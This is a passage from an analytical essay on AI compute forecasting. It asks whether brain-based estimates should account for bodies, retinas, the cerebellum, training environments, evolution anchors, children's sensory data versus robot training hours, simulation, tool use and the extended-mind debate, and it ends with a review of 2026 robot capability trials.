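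She also suggests that body size may not determine brain size. Biologists have often assumed that a bigger body needs a bigger brain to manage it, and that any surplus is available for intelligence. By that measure, capuchin monkeys should outperform gorillas, but they don't. If she is right that the total number of neurons matters more than the surplus, then subtracting a fixed amount for "running the body" is doubtful.

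Carlsmith cites a study of 71 patients whose surgeons had removed one half of the cerebrum to stop severe seizures. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients for whom he gives a comparison. The removed half had been causing the seizures and may have contributed little, so this doesn't prove that healthy people could do without half of their brains. Even if they could, the estimate would fall by only about half.

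### The cerebellum

The best case for a large reduction involves the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. It has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If it served only the body, a system without a body could apparently do without 80% of the brain's neurons.

How much computation that saves depends on what the estimate counts:

| Measure | Cerebellum's share of the brain |
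|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Mass | 10% |
| Energy use | Under 10% |

Most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses. Without them, an estimate based on a fixed amount of computation per neuron, such as the one using Izhikevich's model, would fall from 1e15 to about 2e14 FLOP/s. An estimate based on spikes arriving at synapses would fall much less. Energy use is probably the better guide, because signalling takes a lot of energy, and it suggests a reduction of less than 10%.

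A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum, and some reportedly have normal intelligence. Carlsmith mentions these reports and the objections of researchers who dispute them. A case study, *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, describes how limited the evidence is. Most people with the condition have some remnants of the cerebellum. Outcomes range from early death to movement problems of varying severity. Because so many patients die young, there is little information about how the survivors behave, and it is inconsistent. The survivors may well be the milder cases. Their brains have also had a lifetime to adapt, so their abilities don't show what the cerebellum does in other people.

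Comparisons between species also suggest that the cerebellum does more than control movement. Herculano-Houzel found that the number of neurons in the cerebellum rises in proportion to the number in the cortex, which would be strange if the cerebellum only controlled movement. She thinks increases in both together are a likely source of greater cognitive ability.

Carlsmith decided against cutting his estimate by 80%, for two reasons. The first was that the cerebellum accounts for only a small share of the brain's mass and energy use. The second was that the estimate has to cover everything a brain can do, and some tasks, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy, probably depend on the cerebellum. Both tasks need hands, so the second reason matters little for a system that only reads and writes. The first still applies, and is enough to make a fivefold reduction look optimistic.

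### The whole budget

The table puts these amounts beside the brain-only estimate. The last column shows what each would do to an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Item | FLOP/s | Change to 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-only estimate | 1e13 to 1e17 | |
| Nerve cells outside the brain, by synapse count | 6e10 to 6e14 | About +0.6%, using matching assumptions |
| Two retinas, by Moravec's method | 2e9 | Negligible |
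| Two retinas, by fitted networks | 2e13 to 2e14 | +2% to +20% |
| Muscle forces calculated in software | 4e8 | Negligible |
| One body simulated in real time | 1e10 | +0.001% |
| The same, with software 600 times slower | 6e12 | +0.6% |
| No cerebellum | | −10% to −80% |

The items shouldn't be added together. The synapse count already includes the retinas, for example, and a robot with a body doesn't need to simulate one. The 20% is also an overestimate, because it compares a high estimate of the retina's computation with a low estimate of the brain's.

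If the brain needs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the additions are proportionally larger, and the slow body simulation would add 60%. But a forecaster who believes the brain needs only one operation per spike should also expect an efficient program for the body, and the faster simulator would add only 0.1%.

The largest change in the table reduces the estimate by at most a factor of five, and it applies only to systems without bodies. That is small compared with the estimate's plausible range, which spans a factor of 10,000. To raise the estimate from 1e15 to 1e16 by simulating bodies, a machine would have to simulate about 900,000 of them at once. A finished robot would not need that many, but a developer training one might, and at *DiffNeuSim*'s speed they would take only about a hundred graphics cards to run.

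## Whether training must pay for a body and a world

When a robot practices catching a real cup, nobody has to calculate how the cup falls. But the cup falls at a fixed speed, and the robot may need a great many tries before it learns to catch one. Developers can speed up practice by simulating the cup, the hand and the table, which takes computation. They can also record people handling cups, which means paying wages. Brain-based estimates of training compute usually include neither the computation for simulation nor the wages.

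### A lifetime of learning

The simplest estimate multiplies the brain's run-time compute by the time a person spends learning. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, takes the brain to perform 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s and counts about a billion seconds before the age of 30. The product is 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used 1e15 FLOP/s and got 1e24. (TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change the economy drastically.)

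Companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, but we can estimate it roughly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Training a model on 30 trillion tokens, with 100 billion parameters in use at a time, would take about 2e25 FLOP, twice the top of the lifetime range. Erdil wrote in 2024 that frontier systems already used more training compute than a brain does, and developers have scaled up since.

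He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, since AI systems with as much compute and far more data still can't do everything people can. He expects the brain's advantage to be largest in perception and movement, which evolution has had the longest time to improve. A supporter of embodied cognition could explain the same facts by arguing that the models have had plenty of data, but little of the kind a child gets by acting.

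Even when Cotra took the compute of a human lifetime as her starting point, she put her median estimate for training a thousand times higher. One reason was that AI systems needed much more experience than people. By her count, the language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another reason was that babies may be born with some understanding of faces, language and physics, which a machine would have to acquire.

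None of these totals includes the child's surroundings. But if the system being trained is as large as a brain, simulating its body adds between 0.001% and 0.6% to the computation, depending on the software, which is the same share as at run time.

Today's robot models are much smaller than a brain-sized network. A network with 10 billion parameters that chooses a movement ten times a second needs about 2e11 FLOP/s to run. A fast body simulation, at about 1e10 FLOP/s, would add 5% to that, but one that ran 600 times slower would take 30 times as much computation as the network. The same simulated world can therefore account for most of the computation used to train a small controller but a negligible share for a brain-sized one.

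### What the evolution figure counts

Cotra also made a much higher estimate, for the case in which developers have to repeat most of evolution's search for a brain that learns well. It covers the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons:

1. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds.
2. The typical animal over that time was probably tiny, so she uses a nematode worm, at about 1e4 FLOP/s.
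3. About 1e21 such animals were alive at any moment, which makes 1e25 FLOP/s in all.
4. Multiplying by 1e16 seconds gives 1e41 FLOP.

That is 1e17 times the lifetime figure. She gave it 10% of the weight in her overall forecast and gave the lifetime estimate 5%. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates that extrapolate from existing neural networks, and she reserved 10% for the possibility that even 1e41 is too low.

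There are good reasons to think this estimate is far too high. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than all those nervous systems perform in one second, so by this standard AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Nothing kept evolution's computation to a minimum either, because the number of worms depends on how many the soil can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence needs.

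The estimate leaves out the worms' bodies and the soil. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra assumed that running the model would take much more computation than running its environment. This is clearly right for text, images and video, where the environment is a stream of data. She was less sure about training in a rich simulated world, but thought the assumption would probably still hold, because programs that play video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves and could still be made larger.

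Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a simulation of evolution needs a world as well as brains, because nobody can work out when a worm's neurons fire without knowing what the worm senses. He didn't know how detailed the world would have to be. His suggestions ranged from the video game Minecraft, which he thinks needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might be far beyond any current supercomputer.

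*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists the effect of Sempere's objection as an extra 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP or more, which leaves 1e41 unchanged. The lower figure is what one copy of Minecraft would use in 1e16 seconds. But 1e21 worms would hardly fit in one copy, and the result depends almost entirely on how many animals share a world:

| Simulated world | FLOP over 1e16 seconds | Effect on 1e41 |
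|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft for all animals | 5e27 | None |
| 2e10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth | 1e41 | Doubles it |
| One copy of Minecraft for each animal | 5e48 | Multiplies it by 50 million |

The middle row gives enough compute to simulate about two human bodies for every square metre of land and sea. That seems like plenty for people but very little for worms, since two million worms would share the compute for each square metre.

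Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, had already discussed the same omission. They started from insects instead of worms. About 1e19 insects with 1e5 neurons each make 1e24 neurons, and they raised this to 1e25 to include other animals. To rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, they calculated, a computer would need 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed its model of a neuron was. (The inputs they list actually give about 1e34 at the low end.)

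They point out that evolution had a physically realistic world without having to simulate one. If a simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, it would require an infeasible amount of computation. Letting simulated brains control real robots wouldn't help, because robots move in real time and the important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

But they doubt that a copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. A designer could build a simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning, set clear tests, and score each candidate without simulating its whole life. They guess that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and say they have no good way to choose between these numbers. Given this uncertainty about the search, the computation needed to simulate the world is only one of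 several reasons not to rely on the 1e41 estimate.

### What fits in a genome

Erdil argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for training. The brain has about 1e14 synapses, so storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, while Cotra uses 750. By either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list a trained brain's connection strengths, but it can hold a general layout, a method of learning and some instincts. On this view, evolution designed the network and the training method, and the training happens within a lifetime, so the figure to compare with an AI training run is the lifetime estimate of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP.

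The argument rules out babies being born with an adult's knowledge stored synapse by synapse, but they could still inherit a great deal. A short rule, such as one that connects every cell of one type to its nearest neighbours, can set billions of connections at once. The brain's grid cells, which can be active before an animal has navigated anywhere, are a likely example of such wiring.

The genome's size also doesn't limit how hard it was to find. A ten-character password takes up ten bytes, but guessing it could take years. If the brain's learning method is similarly short and hard to find, developers might need a long search for it, perhaps one that tests candidates in some kind of world. Or they might find it by thinking, or find a different method that works. Erdil's argument makes the lifetime figure a better guide to the compute needed to train with a good method, but not to the compute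 needed to discover one.

### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI lab for 12 years, thinks language models have had too little of the right data. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said at a conference in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 1e14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount of data through the eyes alone.

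The child used to be further ahead. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version in which a child had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. The calculation was:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 eyes × 1e6 nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1e15 bytes

Using one byte per second for each fibre instead of ten would give the newer figure. The total also depends on where one measures. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts signals at the eye's light-sensing cells, before the retina compresses them, and gets 162.5 megabytes per second. Over 16,000 hours that is about 9e15 bytes, roughly 90 times LeCun's newer figure for the same period.

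Counting words reverses the result. Frank (2023) estimates that a child who hears relatively little speech has heard roughly 6 million words by age five. Training on 30 trillion tokens exposes a model to several million times as many.

The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. By LeCun's formula, an hour spent looking at a blank wall provides as much data as an hour in a busy kitchen. Most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but argues that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its data from another. That may be right, since seeing a thousand things fall is a good way to learn about falling. But it also means that knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to bytes. His own models discard details that nobody could predict, such as where each drop of a spilled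 drink will land.

A stronger objection to the comparison is that people blind from birth receive almost none of these bytes yet learn most of what sighted people know. This suggests that the number of bytes from the eyes isn't what matters.

### Experience in hours

Hours are a fairer unit for comparing children with robots, because both have to act in real time. The best-known figures come from the robotics company Generalist. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. By April 2026, Generalist counted over half a million hours for the model's successor, GEN-1. The company hasn't given a total for GEN-1.5, which it released in August, according to Li Yuan's *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026).

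Others have caught up. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of data from people using hand-held grippers, then on further data that included 7,200 hours from its own robots. NVIDIA's Human-1M collection has a million hours of video of people at work, filmed from their own point of view, and NVIDIA has released a tenth of it (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026) also gives a figure of a million hours for the robot model Dyna-2.

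The table compares these with LeCun's 16,000 waking hours, and with how long 1,000 robots would take to collect the same amount if each worked eight hours a day.

| Experience | Hours | Multiple of a child's first four years | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, awake, to age four | 16,000 | 1 | 2 days |
| Xiaomi, own robots | 7,200 | 0.5 | 1 day |
| Xiaomi, hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 6 | 13 days |
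| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 17 | 34 days |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 31 | 63 days |
| Human-1M | 1,000,000 | 63 | 125 days |

GEN-0's 270,000 hours come to 9.7e8 seconds, close to the billion seconds in the lifetime estimate. If only hours of experience mattered, robots would have had a human lifetime of practice by the end of 2025.

The last column is optimistic. Li Yuan quotes an estimate by Ding Yan, a technical head at another robotics company, that 1,000 people would need more than half a year, perhaps a full year, to gather 270,000 hours, or one to two usable hours per person per working day. A fleet of robots would also lose time to breakdowns, waiting for someone to reset the room, and failed attempts that teach it little.

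Most of the hours in the table don't come from robots. Generalist trains its base models only on data from people wearing cheap devices, then uses about one hour of robot data to adapt GEN-1 to each task. The developers are using human bodies in place of robots to collect most of the data. The recordings show what people do with their hands and what happens next, but as O'Shei notes, human video doesn't capture the forces at a robot's joints, touch, or the limits of a particular robot's motors.

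A robot model trained on people's recordings is like the kittens that rode in baskets in Held and Hein's experiment, except that it also gets a record of the movements. If it then needs only an hour of its own practice, most of what it learns about handling objects doesn't have to come from its own body. So far, Generalist has found that an hour is enough for fairly simple tasks.

Collecting the data is a bigger constraint than processing it. Generalist could feed 6.85 years of experience into GEN-0 per day of training, about 60,000 hours. At that speed it could go through the whole data set in four and a half days, and it used up data about 40 times as fast as new data came in. Larger data sets do seem to be worth having. The company found that a model's error in predicting the next movement followed a power law,

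L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

where D is the amount of training data and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Every tenfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by the same proportion. This held only for large enough models. One with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept learning.

Training on footage of physical work raises the requirement for money more than the requirement for FLOP. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) said an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. At those rates, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan, or around $100 million, which is a lot for a start-up but affordable for a large AI company. Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that three frontier AI labs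 are customers of a company that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work.

### Practice in simulation

Simulated practice is far cheaper per hour than footage. The full-body simulator in *DiffNeuSim* produces 8,800 seconds of movement per second on one graphics card, so it could produce a million hours in about five days. If the card rents for a dollar an hour, the million hours would cost a little over $100, about a millionth of the cost of the same amount of footage. One card also produces about 26 times as much experience as 1,000 robots working eight-hour days.

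The comparison understates the cost of simulation. The simulated hours contain a body moving over solid ground, without the kitchens, cloth, tools and other people in the footage. Simulating these and rendering what the robot's cameras would see takes more computation, and someone has to build the scenes. The $100 also excludes the cost of running the controller as it learns.

A controller trained in simulation also loses performance when it moves to a real robot. Simulated friction, motor delays and contact forces are never quite right, and a controller trained for thousands of hours can come to depend on the errors. Developers often vary the simulated physics at random, so that the controller has to work across a range of conditions that they hope includes the real ones. This makes the task harder and requires more training.

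More simulated practice can make up for a loss in efficiency, but not for errors in the physics. If an hour in simulation taught a robot only 1% as much as an hour in reality, one card would still provide the equivalent of 88 real hours every hour. But a robot can't learn to wring out a towel in a simulator that has no model of wet cloth, however long it practices.

How much an error matters depends on the task. Small corrections were enough to make OpenSim's and MuJoCo's arm movements match, and a controller that senses its limb's position can make similar corrections on a real robot. This works well for errors that build up gradually, as in reaching or walking, but less well when one mistake ends the attempt, as when an egg breaks.

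GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after watching a single demonstration, and tbreak reports that this works on a real robot even when the demonstration took place entirely in simulation. The model's training included no simulated data. But the demonstration lasts only a few seconds and shows the model which task to do. The model learned to grip and move things from real recordings, so this apparent case of perfect transfer doesn't show that a robot could have learned those skills in simulation.

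The choice between real and simulated practice matters most if machines still need more experience than people. A thousand lifetimes of a billion seconds each is about 280 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 95 years to collect that much. At *DiffNeuSim*'s speed, 100 graphics cards would take 13 days, and the simulation would use about 1e22 FLOP, or 0.001% of what a brain-sized model would use over the same amount of experience. So a developer who can rely on simulation needs very little extra computation for the body, while one who can't may have to wait decades, buy a much larger fleet, or find a method that learns from less experience.

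A fourth option is to skip most physical training and rely on what a general model has learned from other data. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the painting it had produced after five rounds "astonishingly good". Astra is a general-purpose language model, so the training compute spent on controlling a body was probably close to zero. Painting is more forgiving than catching a falling cup, though, because the paint stays in place while the model works out its next stroke.

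## Work done by notes, tools and surroundings

One of Carlsmith's example tasks is reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. A reviewer will usually look up earlier papers, check some numbers on a computer and perhaps ask a colleague about an unfamiliar method. A brain-only estimate excludes this help. "Human-level" could mean what a person can do with a brain alone, or with a pencil, a computer and colleagues as well. Switching between these meanings can change a forecast a good deal, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about the brain.

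### Turning pieces in Tetris

Some of the best evidence that people use their surroundings to save thought comes from the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the timing of every key press. In their version, one key turned a shape 90 degrees, always in the same direction.

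If Tetris players decided where a shape should go before moving it, a shape with four distinct orientations would need 1.5 turns on average, because shapes arrive in random orientations. Players turned shapes more often than this, and occasionally started turning them within 100 milliseconds, before the whole shape had appeared. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that some of the turns were "epistemic" actions, whose main purpose is to make thinking easier rather than to bring the player closer to the goal.

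A few of the moves are hard to explain any other way. Players were more likely to turn a partly hidden shape when the visible part could belong to more than one shape, and turning it revealed the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Before about 1% of drops, they moved a shape to the side wall and back, apparently to count columns. They did this mostly before long drops, when it is easier to misjudge the column.

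The timings are less convincing. A player can turn a shape on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched or were mirror images. But those seem to be whole response times, which include looking at both shapes and pressing a button. The average times rose steadily from about 600 to 1,300 milliseconds as the angle between the shapes went from zero to 180 degrees, so each 90 degrees added at most about 350 milliseconds. Turning the shape on the screen may therefore save little time, though it spares the player having to hold an imagined shape in memory.

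Researchers also disagree about whether skilled Tetris players make more moves that they then undo. Maglio and Kirsh reported in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that people undid a larger share of their moves as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) studied 173 games by 59 players, most of them at convention tournaments, and found that such moves almost disappeared among experts, as they reported in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*. In one game of more than a million points, their best player handled 1,281 shapes and turned only five of them both ways. Maglio and Kirsh's players had at most about 20 hours of practice, so both findings could be right if people use these moves most while they are still learning. Destefano and colleagues suggest that people work out a move in their heads or on the screen, depending on which is easier at the time.

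A program can rotate a Tetris piece without a rotation button by rearranging at most 16 cells of a grid, which takes a few dozen operations. The button helps people because imagining a rotation is slow and tiring, so how much it helps them is a poor guide to how much computation a machine would need to replace it.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers use Tetris to argue that some thinking happens outside the head. They imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the game's rotate button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. They ask why the button's work should be different, when the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull.

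Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

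A notebook would qualify only if its owner used it much as Otto uses his. He consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily find the information, and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary.

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it. They joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, a nerve releases chemicals that make a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction. Showing that a notebook is part of a mind would require an account of what makes a process count as thinking. They propose that thinking involves states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, unlike the words in Otto's notebook. They also argue that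 brains handle information differently from tools, and that human memory follows psychological laws of its own.

Clark answered that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that this is clearly thinking even though the circles get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa responded that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but not how a mental image comes to be about those circles. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark blames much of the dispute on "crossed wires". He finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" by itself, because it makes no more sense to ask this about a single neuron.

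Adams and Aizawa are right that being connected to a mind isn't enough to make something part of it, and the conditions Otto's notebook has to meet mostly describe a very good connection. But Adams and Aizawa still have to say which differences between a notebook and a memory matter, and they admit that psychology has no settled account of what makes a process cognitive.

A forecaster doesn't need to settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only a tool. Both sides can agree that he finds the museum with it and would probably get lost without it. Whether a machine has to match his mind or only his performance, it needs something that does the notebook's job, and a few kilobytes of storage are enough. The forecaster does have to decide whether the machine gets that storage, which is easier to provide than a muscle or an eye.

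### Models with tools

AI models also offload work when they write notes to themselves, search the web, and use proof checkers to test each step of a formal proof. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes models that write and run programs as "offloading computation to external environments", which is close to how Kirsh and Maglio describe Tetris players.

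The operations a tool performs can be a tiny fraction of those the model performs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked models multiple-choice questions about molecules. In one question, the model had to count the atoms other than hydrogen in the molecule that chemists can write as

C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br

The answer is ten atoms, eight carbon and two bromine. A simple program can find it by reading the 22 characters and adding one for each C or Br. At ten operations per character, this takes about 220 operations.

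Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the study, has 8 billion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 1.6e10 per token. The program therefore uses about one seventy-millionth as many operations as the model uses to write a single token. The real tool was a general chemistry package and surely used more, but even a million operations would be negligible. In one run, the model instead counted atoms in prose until it reached the limit of 256 tokens, which took about 4e12 operations, and got the answer wrong.

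The study tested the same models on the same 504 molecule questions with and without tools. Guessing would score 25%.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 52% | 57% |
| Working tools | 92% | 75% |
| Tools that always answer "no information" | 44% | 51% |
| Tool's answer printed in the question | 99% | 98% |

The third row shows that the gain came from the tools' answers, not from the extra instructions and steps. When both had tools, Phi-4 did worse than Qwen3-8B, largely because it didn't always use them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models were almost always right on these questions when they called a tool, but that rewording the instructions could change how often some models called one.

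Replacing the chemistry tool would take much more computation than the tool itself uses. Mistral-Small-24B has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and scored only 55% without tools, so tripling a model's size is evidently far from enough to replace the tool. Longer reasoning might work better than a larger model, since the researchers kept the answers short and turned off Qwen's longer thinking mode. Counting atoms requires only a small model and a very short program, but a forecaster who banned tools could conclude that it requires an enormous model.

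Tools don't always help. On questions about financial tables that required combining several tool results, using tools lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 73% to 62% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 55% to 22%.

A larger model can sometimes replace a tool. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) measured how well models find the relevant part of a program. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.114 with text search alone and 0.214 with added tools for examining the program's structure. A model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than that with text search alone, at 0.289, and the added tools raised its score only to 0.314. The study flagged both models as possibly having memorised some of the code.

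Better models may need some tools less and get more out of others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools such as navigation aids. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, however, keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model. A stronger model can navigate without aids, but it can also make better use of notes because it knows what to write down and when to read it.

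Tools can also reduce the model's own computation. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared having models call tools one at a time with having them write a short program to call the tools. Writing a program cut token use by 70% to 90% for the three models tested, and two of them also completed clearly more tasks.

### The same tools for both

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, R&D World (2026) lists these scores:

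| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by about 8 points when neither uses tools and by about 6 when both do. But GPT-5.5 with tools scores higher than Opus 4.8 without them.

The effect can be much larger on problems that suit a computer program. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generated new problems, such as sudokus and sorting tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version.

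The same mistake is easy to make when comparing machines with people. A model will seem to need more compute than it really does if it is compared with an accountant who has a spreadsheet and it has none, and less if it can search the web while the person answers from memory. Neither difference has anything to do with the brain, so a forecaster should allow people and machines the same tools.

Which tools to allow when comparing people and machines depends on the question. Putnam contestants get pencil and paper, so a machine should be allowed to write out its working but not to run code. For forecasts about jobs, it makes more sense to give both the person and the machine everything a worker normally has. Anthropic came close to this when it gave Mythos 5 software for designing proteins and found that the model matched or beat skilled human operators, who presumably had similar software.

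Comparing models with unaided human brains is hard because, as Clark and Chalmers point out, people's brains develop around the tools they expect to have. An adult who has used a calculator since childhood may be worse at mental arithmetic than the same brain could have been with different training. Testing that person without a calculator therefore measures their habits as well as their brain's abilities. Testing a model without tools raises a similar problem in reverse, because the model may still remember a great deal of text that a person would have to look up.

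The forecaster also needs to count the computation in any tool that uses a significant amount of it. A calculator adds almost nothing to a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, but protein-design software may itself rely on large neural networks. Human colleagues add the most computation by this accounting. Ten people have 1e16 FLOP/s between them, so a machine that replaces the whole team may need ten times the compute of one that replaces a single member and can still ask the other nine for help.

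## What limits robots in 2026, and what that says about timelines

It is easy to give a program a calculator or a search engine but harder to give it arms, so if "human-level AI" has to include jobs such as clearing tables, its arrival depends on robots as well as on models. Brain-based estimates would help predict the date if robots were short of computing power, but much less if robots lacked training data, good learning methods or good hands.

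### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks. For each task, they graded the best robot of any shape, excluding any that followed a fixed script or were controlled by a remote operator.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; inspecting underwater sites |
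| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

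Robots did best where small errors are harmless or where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick items more than 99% reliably, and possibly up to 99.9%.

Homes are harder because they all differ and keep changing. Rivière and Denain called transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining, the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) had already described it as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Most demonstrations don't test transfer. When one of Physical Intelligence's robots unlocked a door, for example, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that lock.

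Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this matters less, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and nobody has to watch it fold laundry.

### Trials since February

A video of a robot succeeding once doesn't show how often it fails. Figure, a Californian company that makes human-shaped robots, filmed one unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, including closing a drawer with its hip. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure didn't report an error rate or the number of attempts. Since then, several companies have published success rates.

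Generalist released GEN-1 in April and compared it with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining, the general training before a model adapts to a particular task.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, and it folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. Generalist calls this mastery of simple tasks but acknowledges that some other tasks fell short of a 99% success rate. The results are good evidence of reliability but weak evidence that the robots can transfer their skills to new tasks, because they had practised each task beforehand.

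In September, Figure tested transfer in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes that its robots had never entered. Its new model, Helix 2.5, had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict scoring. For instance, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in a room, and a single safety intervention by a person failed the whole trial. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

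The robot had already learned the three chores elsewhere, so only the rooms and objects were new to it. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the robot can generalise at all. That seems too strong, since it made beds it had never seen. But a 56% success rate is far too low to be useful. At that rate for each chore, the robot would finish all three only about 18% of the time.

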